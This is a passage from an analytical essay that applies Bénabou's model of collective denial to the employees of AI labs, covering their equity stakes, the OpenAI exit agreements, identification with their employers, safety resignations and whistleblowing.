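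However, leaders' optimism doesn't always spread to employees lower down, as the hospital surveys and the shuttle engineers' estimates showed. This is consistent with the model, because people can differ in how much they depend on their leaders and how much dread matters to them. But it makes the prediction hard to test unless researchers measure those differences first.

### Protecting critics before anyone needs them

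Suppose one engineer at the plant accepts the bad report and tries to warn the others. If they haven't started work, they would all gain by listening, since their total would be 0 instead of −7. After they have done the work, the warning can't prevent the harm and only takes away their hope, so they may refuse to listen or turn on the engineer. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

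An organization can therefore gain by protecting critics before it knows what they will say. In a group whose members care three times as much about hope and dread (an s of 1.5), each member would score 1 point after bad news if everyone suppressed it and 0 if everyone accepted it, so they would all prefer not to hear it.

But people who know they habitually suppress bad news can't be sure that a good report was really good. They expect 8 points from the project instead of 10, and so lose 3 points of pleasure in looking forward to it. Since nine out of ten reports are good, the habit leaves them 2.6 points worse off on average. Before a report arrived, they would all vote for a rule that made bad news hard to ignore, but after a bad report they would all want to repeal it.

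Bénabou uses this result to explain whistleblower protections, a free press and appointing someone to argue the other side. People usually defend confidential hotlines because they reduce fear. In this model, protection also helps because employees who expect the truth to come out anyway gain less by suppressing it. For this to work, somebody must still see the problem, and managers must be unable to drop the protection when it becomes inconvenient.

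The argument also assumes that people know they fool themselves. If they don't, they enjoy good news fully, and Bénabou acknowledges that denial could then leave them better off on average. But that average includes only members of the group. A leak would also harm the plant's neighbors, who get none of the comforting hope, so outsiders have a reason to insist on protections even if employees don't want them.

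### What the model takes for granted

In the basic model, everyone receives the same news and knows what it means. In practice, an engineering report may leave real doubt about whether a process is safe, so employees who reject it may simply have judged the evidence differently.

In the example with a weight of 0.5, a group can settle into either realism or denial only if s, which measures how much people care about their feelings, is between about 0.46 and 0.60. Below that range everyone faces the truth, and above it everyone denies it. Bénabou shows that such a range can exist but doesn't estimate how many real companies fall into it.

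Another limit is that the basic equation assumes people would work on the project if they had no news about it. With the numbers above, this stops being true if the weight on colleagues exceeds 0.875, because Ruth would get too little of the benefit from her own work. Shares alone therefore can't explain why anyone at a company with thousands of employees works on a project. Salaries and promotions can, and the version of the model with leaders and followers allows for such private rewards.

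The model also assumes that people deceive themselves less when mistakes harm them more. In Mayraz's experiment with farmers and bakers, larger rewards for accuracy didn't reduce wishful thinking. If that result is right, people don't weigh the harms and benefits of denial as the model assumes, although they might still find bad news harder to accept when their colleagues make it worse.

### Waiting for the screams

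Bénabou also developed a version in which people avoid news instead of suppressing it after they hear it. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo tested this version in *Heads in the Sand* (2025) on 465 people, in groups of about 27. Participants knew that they might have to listen to human screams through headphones at the end of the session. They could either find out immediately whether the screams were coming or wait. Each person who chose to find out lowered the volume of any screams by about 2 points out of 100 for the whole group.

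The researchers told some groups that 20 percent of the people in an earlier session had avoided finding out, and told the others that 80 percent had. Participants who heard the higher figure expected 59 percent of their own group to avoid the news, compared with 37 percent among those who heard the lower figure. They were also more likely to avoid it themselves (33 percent against 24 percent). The latter difference was only just statistically significant, but became somewhat larger after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

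Sonderegger and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if various shares of their group avoided the news. The answers varied widely:

| Response to others' avoidance | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Always find out | 42% |
| Avoid the news if enough others do | 21% |
| Avoid the news if few enough others do | 19% |
| Always avoid the news | 9% |
| No clear pattern | 9% |

About as many people did the opposite of what Bénabou's model predicts for a harmful situation as did what it predicts. Avoidance still rose on average because the higher figure made many of the followers switch but had little effect on the people who did the opposite. A different pair of figures might have produced a different average.

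The experiment suggests that avoidance usually spreads only to a limited extent. For every 10 percentage points more avoidance that participants expected, they became about 5 points more likely to avoid the news themselves. At that rate, an initial rise of 10 points would grow to about 20 and then stop. But in some groups, everyone could end up avoiding the news. In simulated groups of followers and people who always avoid the news, increasing the share of constant avoiders from 10 to 20 percent raised median avoidance from 22 to 100 percent.

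Participants' expected feelings support Bénabou's explanation. Those who heard the higher figure expected to feel worse if they learned the screams were coming, but no different if they learned there would be none. This makes sense if they dreaded louder screams. If they had only wanted to fit in, the figure should have changed how they expected to feel in both cases. But the higher figure also made participants think the screams were more likely, which the researchers hadn't expected and which could explain part of the result.

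### Hope and loyalty in small groups

Two other sets of experiments tested parts of the argument, though not whether denial spreads. In the first, reported in *Self-Serving Biases in Beliefs about Collective Outcomes*, Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2021) had groups of six compete at puzzles for a prize. Each group then got a hint, correct two times out of three, about whether it had won. Members responded less to bad hints than to good ones, much as people did when they competed alone. Letting members trade an asset that paid out only if their group won didn't reduce the bias, and may have increased it.

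Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2025) added a second study to the published version of *Self-serving biases in beliefs about collective outcomes* and concluded that the pleasure of looking forward to a good result, rather than the wish to think well of oneself, mattered a lot. This supports Bénabou's assumption about hope. But findings on whether individuals respond differently to good and bad news are mixed, and several studies found no difference.

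In *How Group Identification Distorts Beliefs*, Cacault and Grieder (2019) put 192 participants in Switzerland into random groups of four for an intelligence test. Some knew they belonged to a group and could earn a bonus if it outscored a rival group. They estimated a chance of about 61 percent that their three teammates had beaten three of the rivals. Participants who did not know about the groups estimated a chance of about 55 percent that one set of three strangers had beaten another. The correct answer was 50 percent because the groups were assigned at random.

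Participants who knew about their group also said they felt more attached to its members. But they had a financial reason to hope their teammates did well, whereas the others earned money only for their own scores. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of money. The same problem arises with employees who own shares.

### Four other explanations

A whole company can be too optimistic without anyone suppressing bad news. One possibility is herding, in which people with different information sensibly pay attention to what others do. Ten engineers might each see one slightly worrying reading and say nothing because the other nine look calm. Sharing all ten readings would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help in Bénabou's model, where everyone has already read the same bad report.

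Employees may also honestly disagree with outsiders. Bénabou cites a theory by Van den Steen in which people start with different beliefs and join companies whose leaders share theirs. Such a company would be full of optimists from the start. Researchers would have to ask people for their forecasts before they joined, and again after bad news, to tell this apart from denial.

Employees might instead know about the danger but carry on because the pay is good, or keep quiet to protect their stock options or because they are afraid of their boss. Bénabou argues that if so, their private decisions should reflect what they knew. But he points to employees who kept their company's stock and to mortgage securitization managers who bought homes near the top of the market, which suggests that they did not see the danger.

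These explanations call for different remedies. Anonymous surveys can help when employees are afraid to speak, but not when they are in denial. If employees are in denial because they dread how their colleagues' mistakes will affect them, the company could reduce the dread, for example by guaranteeing a year's pay to anyone who loses their job when a plant closes.

Letting employees sell their shares would also make them less dependent on each other, but being able to sell soon weakens their financial reason to report a known danger. In Bénabou's model, however, an employee who can't sell has more reason not to believe in the danger. A ban on selling could therefore make employees less willing to recognize problems, while making them more willing to report the ones they do recognize.

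## How much do AI lab employees own, and how strongly do they identify?

In Bénabou's model, people are more prone to denial when their fortunes depend on what their colleagues do and they can't sell their stake. Many employees of the leading AI labs are in that position. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, listed on 19 November 2026 in an initial public offering (IPO) priced at $83 a share. Its main rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was still private. Filings and news reports show roughly how much employees at both companies have at stake, but there is much less evidence on how strongly they identify with their employers.

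### Anthropic's $44 million average

News reports often put the average stake at Anthropic at about $44 million per employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows how to calculate this from the prospectus, the document that describes the shares to investors. The prospectus lists 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to employees who stay long enough, and options on about 1.77 billion shares. At $83 a share, these come to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

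More than a third of that total, about $85 billion, was in restricted stock units that employees would receive only if they stayed at the company longer. Employees would also have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise their options, and taxes would further reduce what they kept. However, the total leaves out any shares they had already received.

The average is also far above what a typical employee has. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates by Hill, a private-markets investment firm, that up to 2,800 employees each held more than $10 million. That is about half the staff, so the median is probably around $10 million or a little less. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reports Hill's estimate that 598 employees other than the founders each had at least $100 million. Together they would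 hold at least a quarter of the $232.5 billion. Hill's figures come from a model because the prospectus doesn't list individual holdings. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that CNBC counted at least 400 employees with $100 million or more.

Early employees have so much more mainly because they got their options when the company was worth little. The average option lets its owner buy a share for $2.91, a gain of about $80 at the IPO price. Suppose a later colleague had options to buy at $75, for a gain of $8. A 5 percent fall in the share price, or $4.15, would cut the early employee's gain by about 5 percent and the later colleague's by more than half. So a recent hire with options can have a small stake that is very sensitive to bad news. Restricted stock units are less sensitive because their value changes in proportion to the share price.

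Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day, and can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes further releases of investors' and employees' shares over the following year. Most of the employees' wealth will therefore depend on the share price for some time. The closing price fell from $97.17 on the first day to $88.30 on the second, which reduced the value of employees' options and stock units by about $25 billion, or an average of $4.7 million per employee.

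Employees also have some control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock for non-founder employees that carries votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the people who would lose the most from a lower share price can override the trustees.

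### OpenAI and the labs inside larger companies

OpenAI is a private company, so its employees can't sell their shares on a stock exchange. They mostly wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company offer to buy some of their shares. In August 2026, OpenAI completed a $7 billion purchase of shares from current and former employees at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Employees had sold $6.6 billion worth of shares in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion, and $1.5 billion worth in 2024.

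OpenAI also filed confidentially for an IPO in late May 2026, but the Miami Herald reported that the company had since moved its target date from the fall to 2027.

Nobody has published an average holding for OpenAI comparable to Anthropic's. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay came to about $1.5 million per employee, but that figure covers one year's pay rather than accumulated wealth. CNBC reported that only people who had held their shares for more than two years could take part in the October 2025 sale, so recent hires could not turn their shares into cash.

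Selling shares doesn't always make an employee less dependent on the company. Suppose someone with $10 million of shares sells $3 million of them, and the share price then rises by half. The remaining shares are worth $10.5 million, so this person has more money in the company than before the sale. They also have $3 million that a scandal at the company wouldn't affect, which should make them more willing to risk the rest.

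The other large American labs belong to companies with other businesses:

| Lab | What employees own | How they can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Options and stock in Anthropic | On the stock market, in stages |
| OpenAI | Equity in OpenAI | Mainly in tender offers |
| Google DeepMind | Stock in Google's parent company, Alphabet | On the stock market after vesting |
| Meta's AI division | Stock in Meta | On the stock market after vesting |
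| xAI | Stock in its owner, SpaceX | On the stock market since June 2026, subject to any sale limits |

SpaceX's IPO turned thousands of current and former employees into millionaires, from welders to executives, according to Fortune (2026). There are no published figures for xAI's staff alone, or for average holdings of AI researchers at Google and Meta. Some of those holdings may be very large. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses.

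News about a lab should affect a researcher's holding, whatever its size, less if it is in the lab's parent company than if it is in an independent lab. If a lab accounts for a tenth of its parent's value, a disclosure that lowers the lab's value by 5 percent lowers the parent's by only 0.5 percent. A researcher with $1 million in the parent's stock would lose $5,000, compared with $50,000 if the same money were in an independent lab. The difference would be smaller if the disclosure also hurt the parent's other businesses.

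### What would a 5 percent fall cost?

An estimated 598 Anthropic employees have at least $100 million. Suppose one of them holds exactly $100 million in stock at the IPO price and discloses something that lowers the company's value by 5 percent. She loses $5 million if she still has all her stock, or $4.5 million if she sold the permitted 10 percent on the first day. If taxes eventually take half of what she earns from the stock, the $4.5 million loss is about $2.25 million after tax.

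That is a lot of money, but she would still be very rich. She also lost more than twice as much on paper on the second day of trading, when the price fell by 9 percent. A 5 percent drop is a severe assumption. With the company valued at about $1.5 trillion, it means that one disclosure wiped out $75 billion, and most disclosures would probably do far less damage.

A 5 percent fall would take about $11.6 billion off the employees' options and stock units, an average of $2.2 million for each of the 5,300. She might be willing to give up $5 million herself but still not want to cost her friends money or face them afterwards.

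A recent hire with $2 million in unvested stock units would lose $100,000 from the fall in price, but he could lose the entire $2 million if Anthropic fired him for the disclosure. For people like him, the risk of losing unvested stock is a much stronger reason to stay quiet than the fall in share price. Earlier research on options and silence mostly measured how much equity companies granted, so it can't show which of the two reasons matters more.

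### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity, which could come to more than $100 billion, according to Fore. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a New York Times report that many employees were thinking about family homes and help for relatives, and some were thinking about donations worth millions.

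Pledges to donate make it less likely that a founder will overlook a danger just to get richer. If a founder with $20 billion keeps a fifth of it, a 5 percent fall costs them $200 million of their own $4 billion, instead of $1 billion. But the other $800 million comes out of the donations, and a founder who cares about the causes will mind losing that too.

When a company matches employees' stock donations, a fall in its share price can cost the charity more than it would have cost the employee. Anthropic's job advertisements once offered to match employees' donations of equity three to one, for up to half of an employee's grant. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the large expense that charitable giving has created in the company's accounts. If an employee pledges $1 million of stock and the company adds $3 million more in stock, a 5 percent fall in the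 share price costs the charity $200,000. An employee who kept the original $1 million of stock would lose $50,000.

A pledge to donate shares might even make silence easier to justify, because an employee who plans to pay for malaria nets can tell himself that more people will die if the share price falls. Nobody has tested whether donors at AI labs think this way. The problem would largely disappear if donors transferred their shares early and the charities sold them at once, because the money available for good causes would no longer depend on the company's public image.

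### The OpenAI exit agreements

The hypothetical employee who lost $5 million knew her remaining shares were safe, but people leaving OpenAI in 2024 had reason to think that criticizing the company could cost them everything they had earned there.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which gave them a claim on future profits. Departing employees received a separation agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and from revealing that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign or broke the agreement, they risked losing their vested units.

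Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He wrote that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued that equity at about $1.7 million. A disclosure that lowered OpenAI's value by 5 percent would have cost him about $85,000, a twentieth of what he was willing to give up to keep his right to speak.

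Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published company documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. Altman had signed the founding papers of the entity that managed employees' equity, and those papers gave the company wide powers to cancel it. Letters to departing staff said they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Altman may have signed the papers without reading every clause, but OpenAI's staff had been repeating the threat to people as they left.

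The company could also pressure former employees by excluding them from tender offers. They had few other ways to sell, so their units might have been worth little in practice even if nobody canceled them.

OpenAI backed down within a week. It told former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban applied to both sides, and said it would remove such terms from its standard papers. CNBC reported in June that the company would let current and former employees sell on the same terms in future tender offers. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also unlawfully discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

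Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

When OpenAI dropped the agreements, former employees who already had concerns could voice them. But the agreements still make it hard to interpret the earlier silence of people who left before May 2024, since some may have been content and others protecting their savings.

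### Do the staff identify with their labs?

No AI lab has published results from an identification questionnaire, and no outside researcher appears to have given one to lab employees. The available evidence could reflect identification but has other plausible explanations.

One sign of how strongly employees identify with their lab is that Anthropic tries to hire people who believe in its mission. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cites an Axios report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that they had answered honestly, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly worried that high pay makes it harder to keep people who are there for the mission.

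The question may well favor candidates who care about safety, but it may also favor those who can guess the right answer, and some applicants pay more than $4,000 for coaching. Even a sincere answer is about the company's goals, so it is a sign of commitment rather than identification. A researcher could be devoted to making AI safe and see Anthropic only as the best place to do it this year. She might criticize the company more readily than a colleague who had never thought much about AI risk but took insults to Anthropic personally.

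Retention is another sign of identification. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of people hired by Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. But employees whose shares have doubled in value have a strong reason to stay until the shares vest, however they feel about the company. Employees at the labs with lower retention may also have had better offers from rivals.

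Whether employees leave after Anthropic's IPO could help distinguish between these explanations. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raises the possibility that newly rich employees will leave. If many leave soon after each date when they can sell shares, money was probably keeping them. If few do, identification becomes a more plausible explanation, but so do interesting work and the hope that the share price will rise. Researchers could learn more by giving staff the six-statement questionnaire before and after those dates.

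Employees' decisions about when to sell are just as ambiguous. Earlier in 2026, investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock from Anthropic's staff, who sold less than that. 金融界 suggests that some employees expected a better price after the IPO. They may have had faith in the company, but someone with no attachment to it would also have held on if they expected the price to rise.

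Personal accounts come closer to what the questionnaire measures. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, shortly after leaving. He wrote that although the press often criticized the company, everyone he had met there was trying to do the right thing. He no longer had a job there to protect, so his defense of the company sounds like identification, but it could equally be an accurate description of his colleagues. People who write publicly about a former employer are also not a random sample of its staff.

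### The letter of November 2023

The most striking sign came from almost all of OpenAI's employees at once. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. That mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. The board gave the staff no detailed explanation for the firing.

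Three days later, hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and most of the board members who had fired him left.

About nine in ten employees signed the letter, but it does not prove strong loyalty to OpenAI, because they were threatening to leave. Someone who identified strongly with OpenAI itself should have found that threat hard to make. The signers may have identified instead with Altman, or with the colleagues who would be moving with them. During the crisis, many employees posted the same sentence online, that OpenAI was nothing without its people, which fits an attachment to colleagues at least as well as one to the organization.

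They also had money at stake. Before the firing, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value early that year. The firing put the sale in doubt, but Altman's return saved it, and it went ahead in early 2024. Employees could have signed because they wanted to sell their shares, because they thought the board had acted recklessly, or because nearly everyone else had signed and they didn't want to be asked why they hadn't. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign and had not really wanted to work for Microsoft.

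Signing was also fairly safe. Microsoft had promised to hire anyone who left, and the more people signed, the less likely it was that anyone would have to leave. The 700 signatures are therefore weak evidence of how much any one signer would have given up for OpenAI.

The letter accused the board of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." The signers cited this as evidence that the board was unfit to govern. Anthropic's interviewers now similarly ask candidates to imagine that the company sacrifices itself for safety and makes everyone's stock worthless. OpenAI's employees had no good reason to think in 2023 that safety required such a sacrifice, because the board never made that case to them. If it had, their response would have shown much more clearly whether they were attached to the mission, the company or the money.

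## What have AI lab employees said and done about their employers' risks?

People can think that advanced AI is dangerous without thinking that their own employer makes the danger worse. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), agrees that AI could kill everyone and puts the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). But he writes that Anthropic is "trying its best", although it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and is not clearly on track to have one.

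Coxon and Hubinger disagree about the employer but agree about the technology, and many of their colleagues openly share their view of the technology. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. When the list had 1,134 names, akrolsmir (2026) copied it in *Pacing the Frontier*, showing 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees that November, so roughly one in ten signed.

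If identifying with a lab made employees play down the dangers of AI in general, fewer would probably sign such a statement. But a warning about AI doesn't have to hurt a lab's image. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, mentions skeptics who think the labs talk about the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. The signers, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed competition between companies and countries, not any particular company. Identification is more likely to affect how employees compare their own lab with others.

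### Is it biased to think your own lab is the safer one?

Employees of almost any lab can say that a less careful one would get ahead if theirs slowed down, which is the main reason to suspect bias. They can't all be working for the most careful lab, and the argument can be used to excuse nearly anything their employer does as long as some competitor is worse. Social identity theory predicts this kind of flattering comparison. In July 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's failure to publish safety reports reckless. Employees with shares in their lab also have a financial reason to believe that it should keep going.

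Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia" at work about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

However, the flattering comparison may be correct. Outside reviewers also rated xAI badly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. The institute's index from a year earlier gave Anthropic the best overall grade, though only a C+.

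Some employees also compared the labs before they had any attachment to their current one. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and later joined Anthropic. If Leike thinks Anthropic is safer, that may be why he joined rather than a result of working there. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for its most important problem also counts against the idea that employees simply deceive themselves out of loyalty, since someone protecting the company's image would be unlikely to announce this.

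Even if the employees are right that their lab is safer than its rivals, it doesn't follow that the lab makes the world safer. Suppose that lab B, working alone, would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful lab A then enters the race and is equally likely to finish first:

| | Risk if A finishes first | Risk if B finishes first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | – | 20% | 20% |
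| A joins, nobody rushes | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| A joins, both rush | 16% | 30% | 23% |

In the last row, A's employees are right that their lab is about half as dangerous as B, but the world would have been safer without A. To know which row describes their situation, they would have to know how much their lab speeds up its rivals, and working inside one lab doesn't tell them much about that.

There is therefore more reason to suspect bias in the claim that the lab reduces overall danger than in the claim that it is more careful than others. Employees can compare their lab's testing with published standards, but nobody can check how the AI race would have gone without the lab. In Mayraz's experiment with farmers and bakers, wishful thinking seemed to grow when the evidence was less certain.

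### What surveys have asked

A survey could test this by asking staff at several labs to rate every lab's safety, including their own. If each group rated its own lab higher than the other groups did, at least some of the ratings would be wrong. No published survey appears to have done this, and surveys of AI researchers mostly concern the first belief.

The largest survey is Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which received answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15 percent of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice that. Someone can therefore hold a senior position at a lab and still give an unusually high estimate of the danger, though one person's estimate can't show what lab staff think on average.

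*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning. About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The survey grouped people as safety researchers, academics or industry professionals. The industry group could include employees of both OpenAI and banks, so comparing the groups can't show whether lab employees favor their own employer.

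The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports lab insiders with concerns, has surveyed people inside the labs. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and roughly half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. The results were reported without a sample size or response rate. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may also be more worried than their colleagues, or have paid more attention to company policy.

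Still, the second result bears on what employees believe, because someone who can't tell whether a test result is alarming has to rely on cues such as whether colleagues seem calm or whether managers deserve trust. Identification could easily influence how employees judge those cues.

The group, AIWI, is also surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It tells participants that it will not compare or rank companies, so making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt the company. This may lead loyal employees to answer more frankly, but it also means the results won't show whether staff at one lab are more worried about their employer than staff at another.

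### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, knew much more about their systems' risks than they had to disclose, and used confidentiality agreements to keep employees quiet. The letter comes closer to the second belief, although they accused the industry in general rather than one company.

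| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Currently at OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Currently at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Formerly at OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the thirteen signers had left the company they listed. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. The signers still at OpenAI were all anonymous, and the letter appeared weeks after news broke that OpenAI had threatened departing employees' equity. Fear is an obvious explanation for their anonymity, but other employees may not have signed because they didn't know about the letter or disagreed with it.

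The signers asked companies to end agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization, to support a culture of open criticism, and to promise not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. All four measures would help people voice concerns they already have.

Some companies have since published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI did so in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and Anthropic did so later. In answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI still said they had policies but kept them private.

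### Leaving to speak

Many of the best-known objections came from people who were leaving. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that Ilya Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, followed by several others who worked on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo had left the month before and refused to sign the exit agreement. In January 2025, Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced that he had left OpenAI and was terrified by the pace of AI development. He called the race between the labs a very risky gamble.

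In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "The world is in peril", quoted in a news story on ArcaMax. He attributed the peril to a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, so his resignation is weak evidence that he thought Anthropic itself was making AI more dangerous.

Coxon's accusation was more direct. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticized in the same post. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

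Coxon's short stay could explain both his frankness and how little he had against Anthropic in particular, since four months is not much time to become attached to a company or to see what it does under pressure. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it might, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His claim that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly was mainly a judgment about taking part in the race at all, which is harder to check than a claim that the company had compromised safety.

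According to Huamani, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that a few days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow their rollout of more powerful tools, but paddo describes the essay as a plan to keep building.

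Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* about six weeks before he quit. Hubinger and Amodei signed it too. The same belief about AI led Coxon to resign, Hubinger to stay and criticize the company's lack of a plan, and Amodei to keep running the company. In the normative conflict model, people object when they think a group they care about is harming itself. That fits Hubinger's case better than Coxon's, but this is only a guess, because neither man has filled in an identification questionnaire.

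### Objections that worked

Employees have occasionally changed a company's decision. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and then promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually gave up earlier bans on military uses.

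The Maven protest was about how a customer would use Google's technology, not whether the technology might escape control. But it shows that employees can stop something their employer wants to do, at least for a few years, if enough of them object together and the company needs them.

Concerns that managers resolve internally rarely become public. If a researcher persuades a manager to delay a release for another week of tests, neither of them has any reason to call a reporter. AIWI reviewed whistleblower cases in AI and other technology companies and found that in most of them, employees raised the concern internally first and went outside after that failed. But a review of public cases mostly misses the concerns that were resolved internally, so it can't show how often raising a concern internally works.

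### Five objectors out of 5,300

Public cases also can't show how many employees are worried, because the number who speak out depends both on how many have concerns and on how likely each of them is to speak. Suppose five of Anthropic's 5,300 employees publicly criticize the company. That could happen if 5 percent of the staff share their concerns and one in 53 of those speaks out, or if half the staff share them and only one in 530 of those speaks out.

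Some lab employees have concerns they don't voice publicly. TIME reported in 2024 on a study by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which had heard privately from employees at several labs. One thought their lab had a lax approach to safety. Gladstone did not name the employees or say which lab each worked for. Public criticism therefore understates employees' concern, but these accounts can't show by how much, because worried employees had more reason than contented ones to talk to Gladstone.

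More surprisingly, 267 of the 1,134 signers in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* did not give their names, even though the statement criticized no company and executives of several labs had signed it. Some may only have wanted to avoid attention online. But if nearly a quarter withheld their names from a statement their bosses endorsed, many more would probably hesitate to criticize those bosses.

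Surveying current staff doesn't solve the problem, because employees who doubt the lab's safety may be more likely to leave. Suppose a lab hires 100 people, 30 of whom doubt that it is acting safely. Over two years, 15 of the doubters leave, and so do 7 of the other 70.

| | Doubters | Others | Share who doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At hiring | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Still there after two years | 15 | 63 | 19% |
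| Left | 15 | 7 | 68% |
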